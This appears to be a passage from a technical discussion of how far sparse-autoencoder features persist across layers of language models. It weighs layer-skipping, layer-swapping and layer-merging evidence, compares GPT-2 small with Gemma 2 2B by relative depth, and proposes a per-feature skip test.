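Researchers can also test, without training a dictionary, how much each layer changes. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from language models and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and those with more layers were more robust. This suggests that a model keeps most of what it needs for its prediction when any one layer is removed.

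Passing the layer-skipping test doesn't show that most features survive unchanged, because a model could pass it even if every layer created a new feature. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and a layer adds a new feature of length 1 at right angles to it. The streams before and after the layer have a cosine of 0.995, so skipping the layer barely changes the vector, but it removes the new feature completely. If each of 20 layers adds one such feature, the other 19 can still add theirs when any one layer is skipped.

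Swapping tests whether neighbouring layers depend on each other. If two layers add *a* and *b* to the stream, the two orders give

$$x + a(x) + b\big(x + a(x)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + b(x) + a\big(x + b(x)\big)$$

Swapping two layers doesn't change the results if neither responds to what the other writes. Both layers' features end up in the residual stream either way, but there is no evidence of how long they stay there. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers often cancel part of each other's output, which suggests that a swap could leave unwanted features in the stream even when the final prediction is right.

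In the merging experiments by Verma and colleagues, several layers share one averaged MLP, which is close to repeating a layer. But a repeated block receives a different residual stream each time, so it can write different features at each depth. Reusing weights therefore shows that one function can do the work of several layers, but it doesn't show that those layers have the same features.

Lawson and colleagues found that the residual streams at neighbouring layers become more similar as models get larger. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between a shallow model and a deeper one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. They suggest that the deeper model spreads the same computations over more layers. If so, a feature should persist for more layers in a deeper model, even if it lasts for the same share of the network.

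Relative depth could explain part of the gap in feature persistence between GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, and Gemma 2 2B, with 26. One GPT-2 layer covers about as much relative depth as 2.2 Gemma layers. Under the rough assumption that features disappear at a constant rate per unit of relative depth, 65% survival across one GPT-2 layer would correspond to about 82% across one Gemma layer. The observed figure for Gemma is over 95%, so relative depth would account for roughly half of the difference at most.

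Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on the layers after it, but this test also measures whole vectors. Researchers could test individual features by skipping a layer and encoding the later streams with the SAEs for those layers. A feature that stays active at the same strength didn't depend on the skipped layer on that text, while one that switches off did, either because the layer wrote the feature or because it supplied an input that a later layer used to produce it. Letting the later layers run normally and subtracting the skipped layer's output just before the SAE would help distinguish these cases.
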